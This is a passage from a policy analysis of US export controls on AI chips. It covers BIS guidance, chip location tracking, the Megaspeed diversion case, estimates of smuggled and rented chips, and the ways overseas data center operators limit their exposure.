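BIS applied the prohibition broadly in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which warns about Huawei's Ascend processors and other advanced chips from Chinese designers. BIS said there was a "high probability" that making the chips had required a US license, which echoes the EAR's definition of knowledge. Publishing the warning made it harder for later buyers to say they did not know. BIS tells users to ask their supplier whether BIS authorized the production. It makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its capabilities.

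This is hard on an operator that bought its chips in good faith, since it did not cause the violation and may have no practical way to investigate an earlier sale. But without such a rule, a smuggler could make illegal chips legal to use by selling them once. The knowledge requirement is a reasonable compromise in principle, but an operator may still be tempted not to look closely at where its chips came from, even though deliberate avoidance counts as knowledge.

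To restore support, anyone can tell BIS about the violation and ask for permission to use or service the item under § 764.5(g). If BIS grants permission, the activities it covers are no longer violations. The permission doesn't excuse whoever committed the original violation, and the operator may still need a license to resell the chips. While the request is pending, a cautious supplier will probably refuse to help.

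BIS has also set rules for servicing possibly illegal exports across a whole country. When the United States ended its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004, Libya had a lot of American equipment that might have arrived illegally. BIS called this equipment the "installed base" and let companies service less sensitive items without a license if they reported what they knew about how the items had arrived within 90 days of first servicing them. Other items needed a license, which BIS was inclined to grant for civilian uses. Companies that had taken part in the illegal exports could not use these rules and had to go through the voluntary disclosure process.

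The Libya provision is part of the EAR and sets out who qualifies. BIS's May 2026 assurance to bona fide data center operators is only guidance, so it gives them much less security. If BIS wanted to keep lawful data centers running while it pursued smugglers, it could write a similar provision for advanced chips.

### Whether a supplier can switch chips off

There is no public evidence that Nvidia can remotely disable the data center chips it has sold. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over the H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had "revealed" both location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and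 backdoors".

Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to deny that Washington could turn off its chips, since foreign buyers would not want them if it could. But lying would also be very risky, because many governments and security researchers have the chips and could look for a shutdown mechanism. The denial seems more credible than the accusation, for which the Chinese authorities have published no technical proof.

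A chipmaker could design restrictions into future products. In 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 3060, with software that roughly halved its speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed part of the restriction. A similar limit on data center chips would have to withstand owners who try hard to defeat it and who could also refuse to install updates.

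By late 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that could help customers show where their chips were, although the company had not formally confirmed the location function. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* quotes Nvidia describing a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the health and inventory of a fleet of chips. Nvidia has said the software only reads data and can't control the chips.

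The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the location check uses the chip's confidential-computing features and doesn't rely on GPS. The method depends on network delay. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which sets a maximum distance:

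maximum distance ≈ 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, which is roughly 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds narrows down the location much less, because the chip could be in Beijing or in Johor on a slow connection.

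Even a perfect location check doesn't identify a chip's user, so chips in Johor would give the same result if a Chinese company were renting them over the internet. The check also doesn't stop a chip from working. To switch chips off, a manufacturer would need another mechanism, such as one that prevented each chip from running without a fresh authorization. Location data could still lead a supplier to withdraw support if it gave the supplier knowledge of a violation.

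Congress is considering whether to require location checks for chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. The draft would allow several methods, including facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

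The bill does not require chips to have an off switch. The version Cotton introduced called for a study of additional measures, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, so a later rule might go further. Foster had also been interested in stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters reported in 2025 that his planned legislation would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules, and that preventing startup would be technically harder than tracking chips.

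The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible given the software Nvidia has already developed, but it concerns tracking and is not evidence that Nvidia can disable chips.

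The Chip Security Act was close to passage in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. The House text published on December 8 included all three, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The 2025 bill required location checks before export, as *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse) noted. If the final act takes the same approach, it will have little immediate effect on installed chips that stay where they are.

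### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

The best recent evidence of how BIS treats existing operations comes from chip factories. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix run plants in China that need a steady supply of American equipment and parts. From October 2023, they could receive most of these under validated end-user status.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it intended to grant licenses for the companies to keep operating their existing plants, but did not intend to license expansion or technology upgrades.

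BIS largely kept its promise about the plants' operations. In the last days of 2025, Reuters reported that the US government had approved annual licenses for both companies to bring equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026. Neither seems to have had to stop production. But the companies had less certainty, because they now had to renew each year an approval that previously had no end date, and BIS could use it to limit what they installed.

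This suggests that BIS may let an allied company maintain its existing data center capacity but not expand it. Under that approach, an operator could expect to get replacement parts but not a new generation of chips. A freeze on upgrades would arguably hurt a data center more than a memory plant, because AI chips improve quickly and customers can move their work elsewhere.

The Korean companies also had advantages that most data center operators lack. Their plants make a large share of the world's memory chips, so shutting them would have hurt American buyers, and their government is a close US ally. The Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua had neither advantage. BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018, as it was preparing to start production. American equipment suppliers withdrew their staff, and the company had to abandon its plans for mass production. A Malaysian cloud company with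 mostly local customers would probably get better treatment than Jinhua, but it could not count on treatment as good as Samsung's.

### A worked example

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s in 250 eight-chip servers. It has no spare chips and has ordered another 500. It also sells its customers access to a hosted model from an American provider.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a basis for estimating how quickly the operator would lose chips. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 unexpected interruptions that it attributed to faulty GPUs and another 72 that it attributed to their high-bandwidth memory. The annual rate is:

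f = (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

Meta was counting interruptions, though, not chips it had to throw away. A restart or a repair can fix some faults, so 9% is probably too high for permanent losses. The lower rate of 3% used here assumes that about a third of the faults were permanent, which is only a guess. If N0 is the initial number of chips and t is the time in years, the number still working is:

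N(t) = N0(1 − f)^t

At the 9% rate, for example, the operator has 2,000 × 0.91² ≈ 1,656 working chips after two years. The formula assumes that chips fail independently at a constant rate and that the operator can't repair or replace anything. Older chips may fail more often, and a failed network switch or cooling pump could disable many chips at once.

| Annual loss | Day 1 | Month 3 | Year 2 | Year 5 |
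|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,000 | 1,985 | 1,882 | 1,717 |
| 9% | 2,000 | 1,953 | 1,656 | 1,248 |

If BIS sends Nvidia a letter requiring a license for all advanced chips going to Malaysia, and doesn't approve any, an operator there with 2,000 chips and 500 on order can keep running the chips it has but won't receive the new ones. After three months it will have lost at most about 50 chips to failures, which it could easily mistake for ordinary variation in demand or maintenance. It can still get fans, power supplies and most software. By year 2 it will have lost between 6% and 17% of its chips if it can't replace any. The missing order reduced its planned capacity of 2,500 chips by 20% on the first day, so the lost expansion matters more than the failures for at least two years. Its competitors in other countries will also have bought newer chips.

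Suppose an order names the operator as a barred end user, with BIS adding it to the Entity List and requiring a license for every item subject to the EAR. The same 2,000 chips still work on day 1. But the restriction now applies to all the operator's suppliers, including foreign companies that sell US-made parts, and it covers software updates and ordinary spares as well as advanced chips. American providers of management software and hosted models may also stop serving the operator, even where the law doesn't clearly require it. By month 3 the operator has probably postponed updates and may have lost customers worried about dealing with a listed company. The chip losses by year 2 are the same as in the first case, but the operator may be unable to use all the remaining chips because it also lacks other parts.

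How the failures are spread among servers then matters. The expected share of eight-chip servers in which every chip still works is (1 − f)^(8t). After two years that is 61% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one, or about 154 and 55 of the 250 servers. A server with seven working chips can still answer queries, but it may be awkward to use in a training job designed for full servers. The operator could move working chips between servers. This needs no US license if the chips are lawful and their user and use stay the same, but on most H100 servers the work is delicate.

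If BIS orders the American provider to stop foreign access to its model, the operator's customers lose the model within hours, while all 2,000 chips keep running and remain eligible for normal repairs. By month 3 the operator has probably switched to another provider or loaded an open-weight model onto its own chips. Running an open-weight model would use capacity that the operator had been renting to customers. By year 2 the order may have little effect on the operator's hardware or daily work, as long as some available model is good enough for the tasks its customers had built around the old one.

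## Evidence of diversion and enforcement at overseas data centers

An export order has little effect on chips that are already running, so US controls depend on keeping advanced chips away from barred users, which they have not fully succeeded in doing. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment of the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

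Diversion means sending a chip to a barred user or place without the required license. A trader who buys servers in Malaysia and secretly ships them to Shenzhen is diverting them. A Malaysian company that kept the same servers in Johor and rented them to a developer in Shenzhen in 2025 was generally not diverting them, because such rentals did not yet need a license.

A delivery can also be unlawful if the chips stay in Malaysia but the company receiving them secretly belongs to a Chinese group. Press reports often describe all these arrangements as chips going to China or to Chinese companies, which makes their figures hard to compare.

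### What Megaspeed bought and what it may have done

*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, as one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products.

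More recent figures are much higher. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cites a Fortune article whose headline puts the value of the chips Megaspeed moved to Chinese companies at $7.5 billion. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $50,000, $7.5 billion would buy 150,000 to 250,000 chips.

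None of these figures shows how many chips entered China. The $12 billion covers all the deals, and "moving" chips to Chinese companies could mean renting them out. News reports also differ on what Megaspeed is suspected of doing. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of diverting chips to China in violation of the controls. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

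Whether anyone broke the law may depend on which account is right. If Megaspeed only rented out chips and had no Chinese parent, it probably did nothing that BIS clearly prohibited at the time. If it shipped chips to China without a license, it broke the law. If a Chinese company controlled it, its suppliers needed licenses for everything they delivered after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. BIS now lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, which suggests that it takes the connection seriously but doesn't prove ownership.

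Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A reliable census could rule out large-scale smuggling by accounting for every chip Megaspeed bought. It would not identify who had used the chips over the internet, and investigators will presumably want to repeat the count because Megaspeed paid for it.

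In 2025 Nvidia said that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia now defends itself by saying it did not know about any diversion. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator is demanding the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia. Those letters could matter legally because they might show that Nvidia had "knowledge" in the EAR's broad sense.

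### The investigation and the delay in blacklisting

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not include the results of the inspection.

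Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Megaspeed with anything. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country's authorities had investigated Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute her. They are still examining whether the company broke Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). US officials reportedly suspect Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department has not determined whether she is an agent, and Beijing denies the allegation, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a report from Taiwan.

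On November 23, 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a license to provide the seven companies with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

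Commerce listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. The listing still matters because Nvidia's decision did not bind independent resellers or other companies that sell software and parts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Treasury, State and Defense urged Commerce for months to list Megaspeed. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) quotes a former BIS official who thought Commerce should have done so when its investigation began.

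It isn't clear how Commerce alone could have prevented the listing, since the interagency committee can add a company by majority vote. But Commerce chairs that committee and publishes its decisions. Waiting can also be justified, because a public listing may alert a suspect before prosecutors have gathered their evidence. However, Commerce acted within two weeks of the case becoming a public scandal, which makes that explanation less convincing.

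Lawmakers are investigating two possible explanations for the delay. One is that Nvidia influenced the inquiry. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and reportedly indicated that Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorized this. A Commerce official denied that Kessler had explicitly authorized the contact beforehand and said he told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book". Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

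House Judiciary Committee Democrats asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a conflict of interest because his family's firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, owned Nvidia shares, but they made the question conditional on press reports being accurate. The White House says President Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick, who is due to testify on December 17.

In *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce also asked for briefings on Nvidia's compliance and security controls. Two other Republican chairmen said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic export compliance systems, and whether Jensen Huang had directed the company to act improperly on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang, with whom he had a personal relationship.

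BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, four days after several senators wrote to Commerce about smuggling and remote access. The Information suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause. The rule runs to 132 pages, and BIS had been asking for ideas on rented computing since 2023, so the Megaspeed scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

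### Estimates of diverted chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to work from fragmentary evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

The Financial Times offered a useful comparison a month later. It reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. One common product was a rack of eight B200 chips, which sold for about $489,000:

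$1 billion ÷ ($489,000 ÷ 8) ≈ 16,400 chips

If all the sales had been at this price and the pace had continued, they would have totaled about 65,000 chips a year. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so this roughly matches the CNAS median in computing power, though both figures could be large undercounts.

Nvidia's sales figures are a poor basis for estimating smuggling. In its 2025 fiscal year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Many companies use Singapore to handle invoices for equipment that goes elsewhere, so the difference does not measure smuggling.

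Smuggled chips are also only part of what Chinese companies can get. US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to a November headline from EconoTimes, the publisher of *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Some of these chips may not have been delivered, and many may be less powerful than those smugglers prefer. Still, licensing on that scale could affect China's computing power more than any improvement in catching smugglers.

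### Estimates of rented computing power

No one seems to have published a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, partly because a rental leaves no customs record. The best available method is to add up known deals, which gives a minimum.

Some of these deals are large. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At about 40,000 TPP per chip, the calculation is:

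36,000 × 40,000 = 1.44 billion aggregate TPP

That is 120 times the threshold in the November rule. On 8-bit work, 36,000 B200s would match more than 80,000 H100s, so this one plan would provide more than half as much computing power as 140,000 smuggled H100s. Chinese companies may therefore get at least as much computing power from rentals as from smuggling, but a few press reports aren't enough to establish that. The plan may also change, and ByteDance could use some of the chips for recommender systems, which the November rule exempts.

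### Inspections abroad

In an end-use check, a BIS official visits the recipient of exported goods to see whether the goods are there and whether the recipient is using them as promised. BIS carries out more than a thousand of these checks a year, covering every kind of controlled item. CNAS found in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised BIS's annual budget to about $235 million, or about 3% of the value of the chips in the Fortune headline, but that has to pay for licensing and enforcement worldwide.

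Even a small team can detect large-scale smuggling from a site it can visit. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 5% of its servers. Inspectors choose 60 servers at random from the purchase records and ask to see each one. The probability that all 60 are present is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. This assumes that the records are complete, that the operator does not know in advance which servers they will check, and that they can confirm each machine is genuine. Inspectors usually need the host government's consent, which can give an operator time to prepare.

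To detect an unlawful rental, inspectors would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of who used which machines, and would then have to work out who owned the customers. Counting servers doesn't help, because every chip is where it should be.

### Prosecutions and penalties

The joint statement on Megaspeed says the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes one of these cases, the indictment of four people over exports between September 2023 and November 2025. The table below lists some of the main cases in the United States and Singapore.

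| Case | What prosecutors allege or defendants admitted |
|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men face fraud charges for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people allegedly conspired to export Nvidia chips to China, and about 400 A100s arrived |
| Texas, December 2025 | A company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s |
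| New York, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth |

In the New York case, prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about which servers were still in place. If so, a site check can miss diversion even when BIS carries it out.

Asian authorities have become more active since the Megaspeed scandal. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips, or 5% of CNAS's median estimate for 2024.

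In the joint statement, the departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but they give no figures. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so an eighteen-fold increase in total penalties would mean at least $5.4 billion. The departments were probably using a narrower measure. The largest recent penalties had little to do with data centers. The Applied Materials settlement concerned chipmaking equipment, and Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay about $140 million over design software and hardware sold to a Chinese military university.

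These cases show that large-scale smuggling took place and that prosecutors can sometimes prove it. They reveal little about how often smugglers get caught, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been.

### What an operator must know about its customers' owners

The ownership checks under the November rule may not settle whether an operator needs a license. For example, a 30% Chinese shareholding does not by itself make a Singapore company a restricted customer, but the operator still has to find out whether the shareholder controls the company in some other way, such as through voting rights or a family member's shares.

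In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension until November 9, 2026. Operators should also check whether the extension is back in force before supplying hardware or software to a company partly owned by Megaspeed.

The Megaspeed case shows how hard these checks can be. Nvidia, which has far more resources than most operators, said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but BIS now lists Megaspeed under the name of a company with Chinese origins. Both could be accurate, since people other than shareholders can control a company.

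### Whether the controls restrain Chinese companies

Supporters of the November rule argue that a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. The argument is strong because the developer can keep the finished weights. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased after the US restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that April. The purchase controls evidently affected these companies' behavior, but renting let them avoid much of the intended effect.

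Prices also suggest that the controls have some effect despite smuggling. The Financial Times found that buyers in China paid about 50% more for the B200 racks than similar products cost in the United States. At that premium, a fixed budget buys only two-thirds as many chips. The premium reflects only the chips that buyers managed to find, so it may understate how hard it is to assemble a large cluster.

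It is much harder to show that the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The November 12 Senate letter cited estimates that China's leading models are six to nine months behind American ones, EconoTimes reported. Nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls. Chinese developers can also partly make up for scarce chips by training models more efficiently and by distilling American models.

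Critics reply that the controls push customers toward Chinese chips. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, and its share would be expected to fall when the US bans sales of its best chips to China. It matters more whether the controls have led Chinese manufacturers to produce more chips. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a developer that loses access to rented chips in Johor can buy Huawei chips only by outbidding another customer. Higher demand may still help Huawei expand over several years. The Chinese government also promotes domestic chips for its own reasons, so the effect of the US controls is hard to isolate.

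The claim that the rules burden lawful operators is plausible but largely untested, because the new requirements are only weeks old. Analysts expect the Megaspeed affair to slow business for Singapore companies, according to CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026). BIS was already slow to process licenses, and it has not published country-by-country evidence for the five-country requirement, so a law-abiding operator in Brazil can't tell what its country would have to change. President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20 when he said "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties", although the published rules let companies build data centers abroad.

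There is better evidence that the controls can be policed for chips than for rentals. Commerce noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024 through its own monitoring, so detection was not the main failure. The government then took about two years to restrict the company, and it could have acted faster without more inspectors. Rentals will be harder to police because one office in Singapore can set up many customers that appear unrelated. BIS should learn more after February 17, 2027, when operators that were already over the threshold need licenses to continue. If very few apply, either Chinese companies will have cut back their rentals or operators will be hiding them, and BIS will need usage records to tell which.

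## How operators and host governments reduce their exposure

After losing access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, politicians in several countries argued that a nation should own the computing it depends on. Applied to data centers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A local company that owns a data center controls it.
2. Its control survives an order from a foreign government.
3. The data center will therefore keep operating after such an order.

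A Malaysian owner in Johor largely controls the equipment already in its building. It decides who enters the site and which jobs run, and BIS has no way to switch off the chips. If the owner also has capable local staff, management software on its own servers and a downloaded copy of a model's weights, it could keep serving customers for years.

The argument fails for things the owner doesn't yet have or control, such as replacement chips, software updates, hosted models and US-run management services, because their suppliers must obey US orders. The owner may also have duties under US law. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* points out that an operator with power, cooling and empty racks ready may still need permission to serve certain customers.

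An American company's data center in Johor can receive new chips without a license, but an order to its parent company could shut down the whole service in an evening. A Malaysian-owned site is harder to shut down this way, but it is also harder to expand because it needs a license for new chips.

### Contracts with suppliers and customers

A contract can determine who bears the loss when an export order blocks a delivery, though it can't make an American supplier break US law. Unless the contract says otherwise, the law favors the supplier. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller is generally not in breach if a government order prevents delivery, even if the order "later proves to be invalid". An operator that has prepaid for 500 chips at $30,000 each would have $15 million at stake and little prospect of damages for late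 delivery.

The operator can ask for a contract that gives it a refund for anything the supplier has not delivered within, say, 60 days. It can also ask the supplier to report any export-control order promptly, apply for a license and release the operator from any promise to buy only from that supplier. A small cloud company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from Nvidia. Even a full refund doesn't help much if every other seller needs the same license.

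Large customers can sometimes get stronger commitments from providers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if necessary. The backup would probably help more against an export order, because ECRA leaves few grounds for a lawsuit and the service could be down during the case. But using the backup might require a license if the order covered the software.

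Contracts with the operator's own customers matter just as much since the November rule. An operator that has leased 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for five years may have to cut the service in February 2027 if it can't get a license. Unless the contract allows this, the operator could owe the customer damages for obeying BIS. The operator also needs the customer to disclose its owners and report any change of control. Some customers will refuse these terms or demand a lower price.

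For companies that use hosted models, Greenberg Traurig recommended keeping records of when they suspended access and which model they used instead.

### Spare chips and separate sites

Holding spares protects an operator against failures, but not against falling behind competitors with newer chips. At the annual failure rates of 3% to 9% used earlier, keeping 2,000 H100s running for two years would take between 120 and 360 replacements:

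2,000 × 0.03 × 2 = 120  
2,000 × 0.09 × 2 = 360

At $30,000 each, the spares would cost $3.6 million to $10.8 million, or 6% to 18% of the price of the original chips. Renting them out until they are needed would recover some of the money but would also wear them out. A Malaysian operator that did not stock up before November 19, 2026 now needs its supplier to get a license for the extra chips.

Operators can also separate customers by ownership to reduce the risk that a large rental to a Chinese customer will hold up new chips for the whole data center. An operator could serve its Chinese customers from one site with no more than 757 H100s and run its other sites independently.

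This can be expensive. If the operator rents all 2,000 of its H100s to Chinese companies at $2 per chip-hour, cutting them back to 757 leaves 1,243 idle and loses about $21.8 million a year in revenue until other customers rent them. Keeping the sites separate also means giving up the shared backup and load balancing that make large clouds efficient. The separation works only if the operator knows who owns each customer, including those that rent through a reseller.

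### Fallback models

The cheapest fallback for a hosted model is an account with another provider. It would have worked in June 2026, when Commerce's order named two models from one company. It would not help if BIS restricted all American models above some level of capability, and BIS could also send a second American provider its own letter.

An open-weight model on local servers gives better protection but uses computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one copy needs at least two servers. That is less than 1% of a 250-server data center, but serving many users at once would take more copies.

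Users also have to test the fallback model on their own work in advance. A bank that has validated one model for reviewing contracts can't assume that another will give the same results. Users must check the license too. Meta's terms for some of its image-reading Llama models, for example, grant no rights to companies based in the European Union.

An operator can keep using an open model it already has, but that model may be far behind the best hosted ones within a year or two, and a newer open model may not be available to replace it. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against relying on commercial companies to keep releasing weights.

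### A second chip supplier

Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects an operator if BIS writes to Nvidia alone, but the restrictions of 2022 and 2025 reached both companies at about the same time. Many programs also rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, so customers may have to rewrite and retest code before they can move to AMD's chips.

Chips from a third country don't necessarily avoid US law either. The South Korean company FuriosaAI designs an AI chip called RNGD, which TSMC makes. It performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second and measures about 653 square millimeters:

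512 × 8 = 4,096 TPP  
4,096 ÷ 653 ≈ 6.3

The chip is below the main threshold of 4,800 TPP, but its performance density is above 5.92, so it appears to meet the technical test in entry 3A090. The foreign direct product rule would then probably cover it. If so, a Malaysian company buying it from Seoul would face the same license requirement as for an H100.

Unlike AMD and FuriosaAI, Huawei is unlikely to stop deliveries of its Ascend chips because BIS tells it to. However, BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then soon replaced this with guidance in May 2025 warning that their use could violate General Prohibition Ten. The warning fits the law better, because a violation depends on how the particular chip was made and what its user knows.

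China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or assisted the US measures could be breaking Chinese law. An operator with business in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them.

An episode in Malaysia showed how sensitive the choice of chip supplier had become. On May 19, 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors. The minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day.

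BIS does not seem to have publicly penalized a foreign data center merely for running Huawei's Ascend chips. The legal risk is still serious for an operator that depends on Nvidia, since BIS could restrict its American supplies. An operator already on the Entity List has much less to lose. US controls may therefore push companies toward Huawei most strongly after BIS has cut them off. These companies would then depend on Huawei's limited production and be subject to China's own export controls.

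### Agreements with the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have tried to secure American chips by negotiating with the US government. In May 2025 President Trump visited both countries and announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centers there would get the rest.

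The UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States, including protections against diversion. It also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The licenses took longer. In September 2025 Microsoft got approval to ship the UAE GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s. Two months later the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each allocation comes to as much as 2.1 billion aggregate TPP, 175 times the threshold for rentals in the November rule. G42's allocation is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it would have received under the preliminary agreement.

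G42's chief executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and Humain's said it would not buy from Huawei. These commitments helped both companies get American chips, but also meant giving up the one large supplier that might keep selling to them if the US government stopped allowing the sales.

The agreements support the US claim that countries can gain access by accepting safeguards, but they are a poor model for most other countries because few have as much money as the Gulf states. The UAE also won't own most of the chips on its territory if American companies receive four-fifths of them.

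### Singapore and Malaysia after the November rule

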